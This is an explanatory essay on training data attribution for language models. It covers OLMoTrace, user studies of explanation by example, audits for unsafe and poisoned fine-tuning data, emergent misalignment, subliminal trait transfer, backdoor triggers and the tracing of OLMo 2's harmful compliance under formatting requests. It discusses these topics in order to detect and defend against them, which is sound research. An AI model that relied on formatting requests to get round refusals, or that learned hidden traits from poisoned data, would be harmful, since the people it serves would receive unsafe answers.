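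Liu and colleagues chose exact matches because they assumed that documents containing them are likely to be influential. But they warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. One use they suggest is fact-checking, where the user opens the original web page and judges its reliability.

The highlighting can also mislead in smaller ways. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping matches can produce a highlighted passage that never occurs as a whole in the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the opposite problem in computer code, where renaming a snippet's variables broke the matches into short, common pieces and the true source no longer ranked first. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was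 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method's.

Matches may also occur in parts of an answer that matter less to the user. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by an OLMo model and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is usually short, so a low share is expected, but a user who wants to contest the decision would still have very few matches to examine.

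In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) look for the document that best supports an answer. To know the right document in advance, they generated 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about fictional people, places and things, and trained nine existing models on them. For each article they wrote five questions, paraphrases that kept the facts, and "anti-documents" that kept the topic and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that relies only on resemblance will tend to pick the anti-documents.

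They compared eleven text-search methods with a scorer trained on answers with a known source. The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct version of the article appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

| How the user asks | Best text-search method | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
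| Question inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text around the question | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect question | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The scorer is a clear improvement, but it missed the right article in nearly half of all cases, and in more than four-fifths of cases when the question was indirect. Li and colleagues trained it on answers about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest, but people investigating a real training set rarely have thousands of answers with known sources to train on. None of the eleven rival methods used gradients, so the results don't show how influence functions would have performed. Li and colleagues say that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim, and present the system as an aid for human reviewers.

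### What people do with examples

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care and human resources about what they would want from training data attribution. None of them had heard of it. People who only used a system generally had little interest in its training data, or no time to look into it. Developers cared a lot, because they blamed the data for most of their bugs. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), also based on interviews, found that practitioners liked the general idea of attribution.

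Nguyen and colleagues then had 31 developers try out a mock debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. The developers could choose whether the tool ranked examples by the effect of removing them, relabelling them or giving them more weight, and how it measured that effect. They showed no clear preference in either choice. They clearly preferred seeing ten examples to seeing one, and since ten was the maximum, some may have wanted more. The study did not measure whether the examples helped developers understand the error.

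People can like an explanation and still be misled by it. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments in which 349 people in total judged the decisions of an image classifier. When people saw similar examples alongside the classifier's mistakes, they rated the mistakes as more correct. Presentation also affected ratings. In an experiment with 163 people, reported in *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), drawing a box around the relevant part of each image raised the average correctness rating for some ambiguous images from 2.83 to 3.04.

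Some experiments that gave people a language model's cited sources instead of training examples have had mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 13 instances in which ChatGPT gave a participant a wrong answer. Participants agreed with it in nine of them, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that linked a model's claims to evidence in research papers. They trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. Summarizing earlier experiments, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the support is weak.

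People can check a cited source against the claim it is meant to support, but they may have nothing to check with an influential training example, because it can influence an answer even when it is about a different subject. People are therefore probably at least as easy to mislead with training examples as with citations.

### Plausible examples and false stories

These results support a serious objection to explanation by example:

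1. People accept an explanation when it makes sense to them, and they can't see the model's training to check it.
2. Attribution methods often rank documents that resemble the output near the top, so a list will usually contain something that looks like a reason.
3. The real origin may be thousands of documents, or a pattern that none of them states.
4. So people will often come away with a confident but false story about why the model gave its answer.

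Defenders could argue that the problem is showing the list without any indication of uncertainty. A system could also report that the ten documents account for about 2% of the positive influence it measured, or that a second method chose ten different ones. Li and colleagues want future systems to report how reliable their results are as well as which documents rank highest. This would make the explanation more accurate, but the *PaperTrail* result suggests that people can become more sceptical and still act in the same way.

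Another remedy is to describe groups of documents. "The model has seen many pages that calculate slopes in code" is closer to what Ruis and colleagues found than any single page would be, and developers in the survey preferred groups. But someone has to decide what the documents in a group have in common, and that description can also be false. It needs its own test, such as retraining without the group.

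The remaining option is to explain why the model gave one answer and not another. The influence contrast that Sindlinger and colleagues used subtracts a training example's score for the alternative answer from its score for the answer the model gave. A general history of the bridge might score 0.08 for both the wrong opening date and the right one, so the difference is zero and it drops out. A page with the wrong date might score 0.05 for the wrong date and −0.02 for the right one, which gives it 0.07 and moves it up the list. This removes much of the background that makes bare lists confusing, and it suits people who want to contest an answer, since they usually have a different one in mind. But the result depends on the alternative chosen. Comparing two dates can't explain why the model gave a date at all when it could have said that it didn't know.

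Users can also check an answer without attribution, by comparing several responses to the same prompt. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw ten responses cross-checked them and took agreement as a sign of accuracy. This can expose a guess, because guesses tend to vary, but it wouldn't expose the wrong opening date, since a model that had learned that date from 50 documents would probably repeat it in all ten responses.

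## Auditing a training set for harmful data

If a chatbot recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, its training data may contain other bad advice that no user has seen yet. An audit is a search of the dataset for examples that shouldn't be there. These include mislabelled examples, unsafe advice, private information, and *poisoned* examples, which someone planted to change how the model behaves.

Auditors can read the data themselves or use a moderation classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Both approaches judge an example by its content, while attribution ranks it by its estimated effect on the model. The argument for using attribution is:

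1. A small amount of harmful data can be enough to make a model behave badly.
2. Nobody can read a whole training set, and a classifier finds only the kinds of harm its developers planned for.
3. Some harmful examples look harmless, while some alarming ones have little effect.
4. Attribution ranks examples by effect and needs only a few samples of the bad behaviour to start from.
5. Auditors who read from the top of the ranking will therefore find more of the data that matters.

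Training data attribution works better for some auditing problems than for others. A home address in the training data can be a privacy violation even if it has no measurable effect on the model, so it is better to search for text that looks like an address. A model can't easily learn a wrong label from the rest of the data, so Koh and Liang proposed looking for mislabelled examples among those with the most influence on their own loss. Auditors can do this without starting from a bad output. Most recent auditing work on language models deals with unsafe data.

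### Searching from known unsafe examples

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid unsafe conversations in an ordinary fine-tuning set and tried to find them with a method they call DABUF. They started with 41,573 ordinary conversations and added 224 from ToxicChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. In 97 of these, the chatbot gave an unsafe reply to an unsafe request. In the other 127, it replied safely, for example by refusing. The unsafe conversations made up about 0.23% of the data. (The paper puts the share below 0.025%, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

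DABUF works as follows:

1. Llama-Guard, a moderation classifier, screens the whole training set and picks out fewer than 200 suspicious examples.
2. People read these and keep the ones that really are unsafe. The ToxicChat test used 30.
3. The software computes the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss on the verified examples and compresses it to 8,192 numbers.
4. It does the same for every training example and scores each one by the cosine similarity of the two gradients.
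5. The developer deletes the 100 examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Pan and colleagues tried starting the search from the model's harmful outputs, but this hardly worked. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe and recall is the share of unsafe examples that the method flags. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one would score about 0.2% here. The method scored 4.7% when it started from the outputs of Llama-3-8B, compared with 52.0% when it started from the verified examples.

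Pan and colleagues blame the length of the outputs. Most words in a long harmful answer are harmless, and their gradients outweigh those of the harmful words. In their tests, single-token queries such as "poison" and "weapon" were much better at finding unsafe examples than "and" or "the". Yu and colleagues found the same effect in the training documents. A revised version of the DABUF paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026), treats the mixed content of the target texts as a key limitation of existing methods, including those that compare a model's internal states.

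The table compares DABUF with four other filters, with Llama-3-8B as the fine-tuned model. Pan and colleagues used XSTest-Response, another set of unsafe exchanges, in a separate run. The last two columns give the share of unsafe test requests that the model complied with after retraining.

| Filter | Detection, ToxicChat | Detection, XSTest-Response | Unsafe replies, ToxicChat | Unsafe replies, XSTest-Response |
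|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93.3% | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 11.7% | 11.8% | 96.7% | 25% |
| GradSafe | 30.7% | 47.3% | 93.3% | 25% |
| Llama-Guard | 30.3% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 50% |
| Wildguard | 44.5% | 85.9% | 90.0% | 15% |
| DABUF | 52.0% | 74.1% | 86.7% | 5% |

DABUF was the best detector on ToxicChat, but Wildguard and Llama-Guard beat it on XSTest-Response. Pan and colleagues explain that XSTest-Response contains the explicit kinds of harm that classifiers like Wildguard were trained on. On ToxicChat, 51 of DABUF's top 100 examples were unsafe, compared with 46 of Wildguard's. Since the 30 verified examples also came from the training set, some of those 51 may be ones the reviewers had already found.

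DABUF's advantage is clearer in the retraining results. Its models gave the fewest unsafe replies in both tests, including with Gemma-2-9B. On XSTest-Response, DABUF's top 100 had two fewer unsafe examples than Wildguard's, yet its retrained model was safer, which is consistent with DABUF picking the examples with the largest effect. But the tests used only 30 and 20 requests, so its lead over Wildguard on Llama-3-8B is just one request on ToxicChat and two on XSTest-Response.

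Pan and colleagues also tested gender bias, a harm that moderation classifiers don't cover. They took 10,000 short biographies labelled with the person's occupation and added 150 of female physicians, which they had relabelled as nurses. Because the model's answers were short, they could use 50 biased answers as the query without needing a classifier. With Llama-3-8B, their method's top 100 examples included 61 of the relabelled biographies, compared with 50 for a comparison of text embeddings.

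Deleting DABUF's top 100 examples barely helped Llama-3-8B. The model had recognised male physicians as physicians more often than female ones, by 16 percentage points, and the deletion only reduced this gap to 14. This isn't surprising, because 89 of the relabelled biographies were still in the data. For Gemma-2-9B, the gap fell from 8 points to 2. Deleting the top 100 from the embedding comparison increased Llama's gap to 28 points, even though half of those examples were relabelled biographies. Deleting a list that includes many harmful examples may therefore not improve the model, because removing the other examples on the list can also affect its behaviour.

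### Replacing the query with a concept

The trouble with long outputs is part of a wider problem with ordinary queries. Such a query is the loss on one particular text, so its gradient depends on the topic, names and phrasing as well as on whatever made the text harmful. The influence formula does not separate the features the auditor cares about from the rest, so a training example that shares only the phrasing can score as highly as one that shares the harm.

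*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) gives an example in which a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge by encouraging violence, but also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by subject, using a tool that splits a model's activations into recognisable features. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences among the most influential on this reply. With the researchers' own method, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

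Their method replaces the query with a direction in the model's activations. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait such as "evil" may correspond to a direction in this space. One way to find it is to average the activations over many evil replies and subtract the average over ordinary replies. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for a text $x$ and $v$ is the direction, the dot product $v\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Concept Influence uses this number in place of the loss on the answer:

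$$\text{score}(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

The minus sign makes the score positive if giving more weight to the training example $z$ would strengthen the concept. The method still needs a text $x$, usually one of the model's own replies, so the wording of $x$ can still affect the scores. But the score now estimates how much $z$ made the reply more evil, rather than how much it made the reply's exact words more likely.

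This takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues show that two much faster methods are rough approximations of it:

1. Drop the Hessian, as gradient similarity does.
2. Split each gradient into two parts: how the quantity depends on the activations, and how the activations depend on the parameters. For the concept, the first part is just $v$. Ignore the second part of both gradients, which leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$.
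3. The list $-\nabla_a\ell(z)$ gives the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Approximate it by the activations for the training answer minus those for the answer the model would give now. The result is *projection difference*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had already proposed in 2025.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. The result is the *vector filter*, $v\cdot a(z)$, which only measures how strongly the training example activates the concept.

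Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The vector filter was over 20 times faster than either influence method, and the true gap is larger because these times exclude computing and inverting the Hessian.

The vector filter is faster than projection difference, but it ignores how the model would have answered on its own. Suppose one training answer measures 5 on the evil direction and the model's own answer to the same question measures 4.5, while another training answer measures 3 and the model's own answer measures 0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, but the second would probably change the model more. Projection difference ranks the second higher because it exceeds the model's own answer by 3, compared with 0.5 for the first. The vector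 filter's score describes how the model represents an example before fine-tuning rather than estimating the example's effect, so it is closer to a classifier's score.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmful and half was a normal version of the same task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, and a language model rated the results for evil from 0 to 100. Then they removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and rated it again.

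Removing the top examples substantially lowered the rating for all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked best on each. Training on only the top 10–20% of the harmful data could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, projection difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice.

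The fast methods worked well when the training data resembled the bad behaviour, as with opinions and medical advice, but failed where the link was less obvious. For the maths problems, the vector filter sometimes didn't find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't resemble evil behaviour, even in the model's activations, and is harmful only because of how training on it changes the model. Auditors would most want attribution in these cases, which need the slower methods.

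Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of volunteer-written conversations, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest produced the same instruction-following score with an evil rating of 0.8, the best result of any method. A developer who wants to keep a small safe subset may not need gradients, since it doesn't matter if the filter discards many harmless examples.

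### When harm is rare

Half of the data in the misalignment tests was harmful, which makes harmful examples much easier to find than in a typical audit. Suppose instead that a training set has one million examples, of which 100 are harmful, and an attribution method ranks 80 of those 100 in its top 1,000. A reviewer who reads the top 1,000 finds that only 8% are harmful.

This is still a very good result. Only 0.01% of the dataset is harmful, so the list is 800 times richer in harmful examples than a random sample. At a minute per example, the reviewer could read the list in about 17 hours, while reading the whole dataset would take around eight years of full-time work.

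Now suppose the developer deletes the whole list without reading it. This removes 920 harmless examples and leaves 20 harmful ones. Losing even 920 examples out of a million could matter, because they aren't a random selection. If many of them are polite refusals of harmful requests, the developer has deleted some of the data that makes the model safe. The remaining 20 harmful examples could also be enough to cause the behaviour, just as a model could learn the wrong opening date for the bridge from five documents out of 50.

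The method in this example wrongly flags about one in every 1,087 harmless examples. If half of the million examples were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 400,000 harmful examples and about 460 harmless ones. Nearly 99.9% of the flagged examples would then be harmful, compared with 8% in the original example, because harmful data would be much more common. High precision on a balanced test set therefore doesn't show how many harmless examples an auditor will have to read.

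In a real audit, nobody knows that there are 100 harmful examples to find. An auditor who has found 80 can't easily tell how many are left, because a random sample of 10,000 from the rest of the data would contain only 0.2 of the remaining 20 on average. One solution is to plant known harmful examples before running the search and see how many of them it finds. This works only if the planted examples resemble the ones the auditor is looking for.

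A study of image generators, *No Safe Dose* (2026), shows that the leftovers can matter. The researchers trained models on sets of images with different shares that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe. With 1.21% flagged images, 20.0% of the model's outputs on a set of test prompts were unsafe. Halving the share to 0.6% reduced this only to 18.4%, and removing all the flagged images reduced it to 15.6%. (These figures are for one training seed.)

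The study also found that four classifiers disagreed about which images were unsafe, flagging 1.2%, 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8% of the same 7.94 million images. The number of harmful examples in an audit therefore depends partly on which classifier is used, and so do the method's precision and recall.

### Data that looks innocuous

A reviewer who reads a harmful example can usually recognise it, but not in cases of *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, it also came to prefer owls. Misalignment can spread in the same way. According to the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the trait passes to the student even after the researchers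 remove any references to it from the data.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and the student shared the same base model. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the mechanism is unclear and the traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees. Later studies differ on how general the effect is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new fine-tuning tasks. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Both could be right if the effect occurs in many tasks but only with certain training methods.

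In principle, gradient-based attribution can detect subliminal learning because it doesn't depend on what the training text is about. If learning the sequence "845, 778, 982" moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer "owl" more likely, the sequence gets a positive score. BM25 and moderation classifiers can't find this connection because the text contains nothing about owls.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models, using gradient similarity, a variant of it that contrasts two queries, and EK-FAC. The methods identified the responsible data in some settings, but not reliably, and some approximations were more reliable than others. The paper also compared them with a method that looks for *divergence tokens*, the points where a teacher with a different trait would have written something else.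 This baseline is strong, but it requires access to those other teachers, which an auditor with only the number sequences wouldn't have.

Even a perfect ranking would be hard to use. A reviewer looking at ten lists of numbers can't tell whether they are the cause or the method has made a mistake, so human review can no longer catch the method's mistakes. Retraining without the flagged lists could still show whether the method found something real, but if each list contributes only a little, the auditor may have to delete a large part of the dataset to see any difference.

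The auditor also needs to know which traits to ask about. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often becomes more likely to show both the teacher's trait and related traits. If the teacher's favourite colour is emerald, for example, an auditor who asks only about emerald could miss a change in the student's liking for similar colours.

A provenance record may be more useful here than any score. If it shows that a model with the same base as the student wrote the number sequences, the developer has reason to distrust the whole dataset before training begins. Cloud and colleagues' findings suggest that a new dataset from a teacher with a different base model would avoid the problem. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also describes a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

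### Classifiers and language-model judges

For ordinary unsafe text, the main objection to attribution is that simpler tools are enough. A classifier needs no gradients and no access to the trained model, and its developers can reuse it on any dataset. DABUF itself starts with a classifier. If classifiers find as much unsafe data as attribution does, attribution adds a lot of computation for little benefit.

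Jiao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and compared attribution methods with classifiers, then repeated the test with safe replies to harmful requests included in the ordinary data. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for some of the methods, averaged over several sets of unsafe data. DABUF's scoring closely follows LESS, a form of gradient similarity.

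| Method | Without safe replies | With safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard | 82.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-Guard | 78.2% | 76.6% |
| Activation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 58.5% |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.7% | 37.2% |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 60.9% | 33.4% |

The safe replies made almost no difference to the classifiers, but the other methods flagged many of them as unsafe. Training on a refusal should make a model less likely to comply with harmful requests, so a method that measured the effect of training would rank refusals and unsafe replies at opposite ends. The other methods seem to be responding to what both kinds of reply have in common, such as the request itself.

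Pan and colleagues' data also included safe replies, and DABUF did better than Wildguard on one of their datasets and worse on the other. The two studies used similar methods, so the results evidently depend heavily on the choice of data and starting examples. Jiao and colleagues also found that deleting the 30 examples LESS ranked highest improved safety more after retraining. As with DABUF, attribution looks better when judged by the safety of the retrained model than by the number of unsafe examples found.

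Defenders of attribution can reply that these tests use kinds of harm that classifiers can already detect. No classifier exists for every way data can damage a model. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety but are hard to spot by reading. Its method detects these examples from the model's internal representations, so examining a model's internals can help find harmful data without a full influence calculation.

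The experiment with relabelled physicians supports this reply less than it first appears to. Pan and colleagues compared DABUF only with text embeddings, on the grounds that safety classifiers don't cover gender bias. But a general-purpose language model judge can look for almost any kind of harm that someone can describe. One of the relabelled biographies describes a "Dr. Ho" who went to medical school, and a model that reads each biography and checks whether the label "nurse" is plausible might well find most of the errors.

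The hard part is describing the harm to look for. A language model could easily find the wrong solutions in the maths dataset, but an auditor investigating malicious replies has no obvious reason to look for bad arithmetic. To find out what to look for, the auditor could run a slow attribution method on a sample of the data and notice that the top examples contain mistakes in sums. A language model, which is faster, could then search the full dataset for similar mistakes, and the auditor could check the guess with a retraining test.

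This still assumes that somebody has noticed the malicious replies. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need this. They trained a model with 33 million parameters to write stories normally but to respond with hostile text whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They compared the features inside the model before and after this training to find the new ones, without using any information about the trigger or the hostile text, and used those features as the query for Concept Influence. The ranking separated the examples with the trigger from the rest almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.6%. The experiment needed a copy of the model from before the bad training, which an auditor of a fine-tuning set will often have, but no such clean model exists for a pretraining corpus.

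## Tracing harmful behaviour to its source

Unlike an audit, tracing works backwards from a behaviour that someone has already seen. If a chatbot recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, the cause could be in any of four places:

- pretraining text, such as forum posts that praise the mixture;
- post-training examples, such as sample answers that give household tips without any warnings;
- a reward signal, the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase, which might favour short and confident answers;
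- material the model receives at run time, such as a retrieved web page, or a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that asks it not to lecture users.

Attribution over training examples directly covers only pretraining text and post-training examples. A developer who kept the answers a model wrote during reinforcement learning could rank those too, but the ranking wouldn't show why they earned high rewards. A system prompt isn't in the training data. If one caused the harmful behaviour, the method would still return a ranked list of training examples, probably with a document on the same topic at the top, and the developer couldn't tell from the list that the cause was elsewhere.

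### Faulty preference data in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) followed one harmful behaviour from its discovery to retraining. The study used OLMo 2, a model for which the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The institute fine-tuned the model on examples, then applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to give the accepted one than the rejected one. An automated process produced the 378,341 pairs of answers by collecting answers from a pool of 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The best answer became the accepted one, and a random other answer became the rejected one.

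After DPO, the model usually refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting request such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version 25% of the time. Before DPO, the rate was close to zero. Standard safety tests tend to leave out formatting requests, even though ordinary users make them routinely.

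Xiao and Aranguri's score compares what changed in the model's answers with what each preference pair teaches:

1. Take a prompt $p$ that the model answers with $r_0$ before DPO and $r_1$ after it. Run both answers through the earlier model and average its activations over each answer.
2. Subtract the average for $r_0$ from the average for $r_1$. The result is a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
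3. For each preference pair $d$, use the same earlier model to subtract the average for the rejected answer $r_d^-$ from the average for the accepted answer $r_d^+$. This approximates the direction in which the pair pushes the model.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two directions:

$$\text{score}(d)=\cos\Big(\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\;\;\bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-)\Big)$$

Researchers found a harmful behaviour without looking for it. They computed attribution scores between random samples of user prompts and preference pairs, then sorted both so that similar ones were side by side. People read the resulting clusters to work out what each was about. One was about bold headings and another about longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before direct preference optimisation (DPO) and fulfilled afterwards.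 This method partly solves the auditor's problem of not knowing which behaviour to ask about.

To trace the behaviour, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 that drew a harmful answer only from the DPO model and only with a formatting request. They then averaged the directions for these 150 prompts. When they added this average to the earlier model's activations, harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting request but hardly rose on prompts without one. The direction therefore represents this particular behaviour rather than harm in general.

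Xiao and Aranguri tested whether the highest-ranked pairs had taught the behaviour by repeating DPO from the same checkpoint after either deleting those pairs or switching their labels, so that the rejected answer became the accepted one. For comparison, they ranked the pairs with LESS, with a language-model judge that measured how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one, and at random. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining, which was 7.6% with the original data.

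| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Language-model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Activation score | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

With 30,000 pairs, the activation score did best. Deleting the pairs it selected cut harmful answers by about 63%, and switching their labels instead cut harmful answers by 78%. Deleting 30,000 random pairs made little difference.

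Switching 30,000 *random* pairs also cut harmful answers by 35%, so the 78% reduction can't all be credited to choosing pairs by activation score. Reversing the labels on 8% of the data probably weakens everything the model learns from DPO, including the harmful compliance. The model's score on a maths benchmark also fell from 72.5% to between 68% and 69%, however the pairs were chosen. Choosing pairs by activation score left about two-thirds fewer harmful answers than choosing them at random.

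The ranking of the methods is less settled than the last column suggests. Deleting only 3,000 pairs selected by the judge lowered the rate to 3.5%, while matching that with the activation score took several times as many deletions. LESS nearly matched the activation score's best deletion result with 12,000 pairs, but did worse with 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy for training examples that are less like the query, and that similarity of meaning remains more reliable. But their error bars cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs, and the three random deletions alone differ by 1.5 percentage points.

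Ranking all the pairs cost about 30 dollars with the activation score, 320 with LESS and 500 with the judge. The first two figures leave out the work of finding the 150 prompts that both methods used. The judge didn't need these prompts. For each of the 8,000 candidates, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers with a formatting request and 100 without from each of the two checkpoints, so a language model had to rate 3.2 million answers.

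Even the best deletion left a rate of 2.9%, so the model must still have learned some of the behaviour from the other 348,341 pairs. They may include more pairs in which the accepted answer complies with a harmful request. Or perhaps good pairs, which reward the model for following formatting instructions closely, make it slightly more likely to follow the rest of the request.

The boundary between good and bad pairs isn't obvious either. In one high-scoring pair, the user asks for a medieval British insult for someone called Tobi. The accepted answer compares him unfavourably with a turnip, and the rejected one is a refusal. Many people would agree with GPT-4o's choice of the insult, even if training on thousands of similar pairs makes the model refuse less often.

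Xiao and Aranguri also tried removing every pair that contained an answer from any of the four source models most over-represented among the top 3,000 pairs. This worked better than deleting individual pairs, and with a variant of their score it brought the rate down to 1.2%. But those four models had written the accepted answer in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset. Ranking by the activation score and by the judge gave two sets of four models with none in common, and removing either set cut harmful answers by at least 60%. The two removals share some pairs, because each pair holds answers from two models. Still, without a test that removes four randomly chosen models, it's hard to know how much of the drop came from finding the right ones.

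### Tracing to whole datasets

If removing whole sources works better than removing single examples, the source may be the better unit to trace. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, argue for this directly:

1. Developers usually act on whole datasets or large parts of them, by auditing, reweighting or removing them.
2. Complex behaviour tends to come from the general character of one or more datasets, so deleting a few flagged examples often leaves it in place.
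3. Scores computed after training take a lot of computation and become unstable when a model has gone through several stages with different objectives.
4. A model should therefore learn, while it trains, which dataset each kind of answer comes from.

DebugLM trains on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary question and answer, and the other adds a debug marker before the question and, after the answer, a tag naming the example's dataset. A developer can later put the marker before a question to get a tag with the answer, while other users get only the answer.

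Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, four for instruction tuning and one for reinforcement learning. The datasets covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous knowledge. On held-out questions, both models identified the right dataset about 96% of the time on average, compared with 57–58% for BM25. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier trained on the same mixture did better, scoring 98.0% and 98.6%.

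The classifier's success weakens the case for reading the tags causally. The classifier was not part of the model that wrote the answers, so it can only have matched each text to the dataset it resembles. A model could pass the same test in the same way, without access to how it learned its answer.

Mo and colleagues offer other evidence that the tags reflect more than surface wording. When they made the questions multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter, the tags stayed accurate, while the accuracy of text-matching methods fell sharply. However, the model still had the question in its input, and a question about symptoms points to the medical dataset whatever the answer is. On questions that needed facts from two sources, the models identified both sources more than 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for the classifier. But the models had ten attempts at each question,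 and wrong tags didn't count against them.

A developer can also put a dataset's tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset. This worked almost perfectly, with hardly any refusals on other subjects. It lets the developer contain a problem quickly while looking for its cause, but the model has only learned to refuse and still retains what it learned from the dataset.

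Mo and colleagues didn't retrain the model without a dataset to check whether the behaviour tagged with that dataset disappeared. This test would matter most where a dataset doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes, as with the wrong maths solutions that made a model malicious in the Concept Influence experiments. A model that tags by resemblance would probably tag a malicious reply as coming from a dataset of unsafe conversations. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that DebugLM can't help with models trained without tags, that it may not scale to millions of overlapping sources, and that someone could train a model to give false tags.

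### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless behaviour to a reward, a source that no tag or ranking of documents would have identified. ChatGPT had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, and its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

By the time of GPT-5.4, most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

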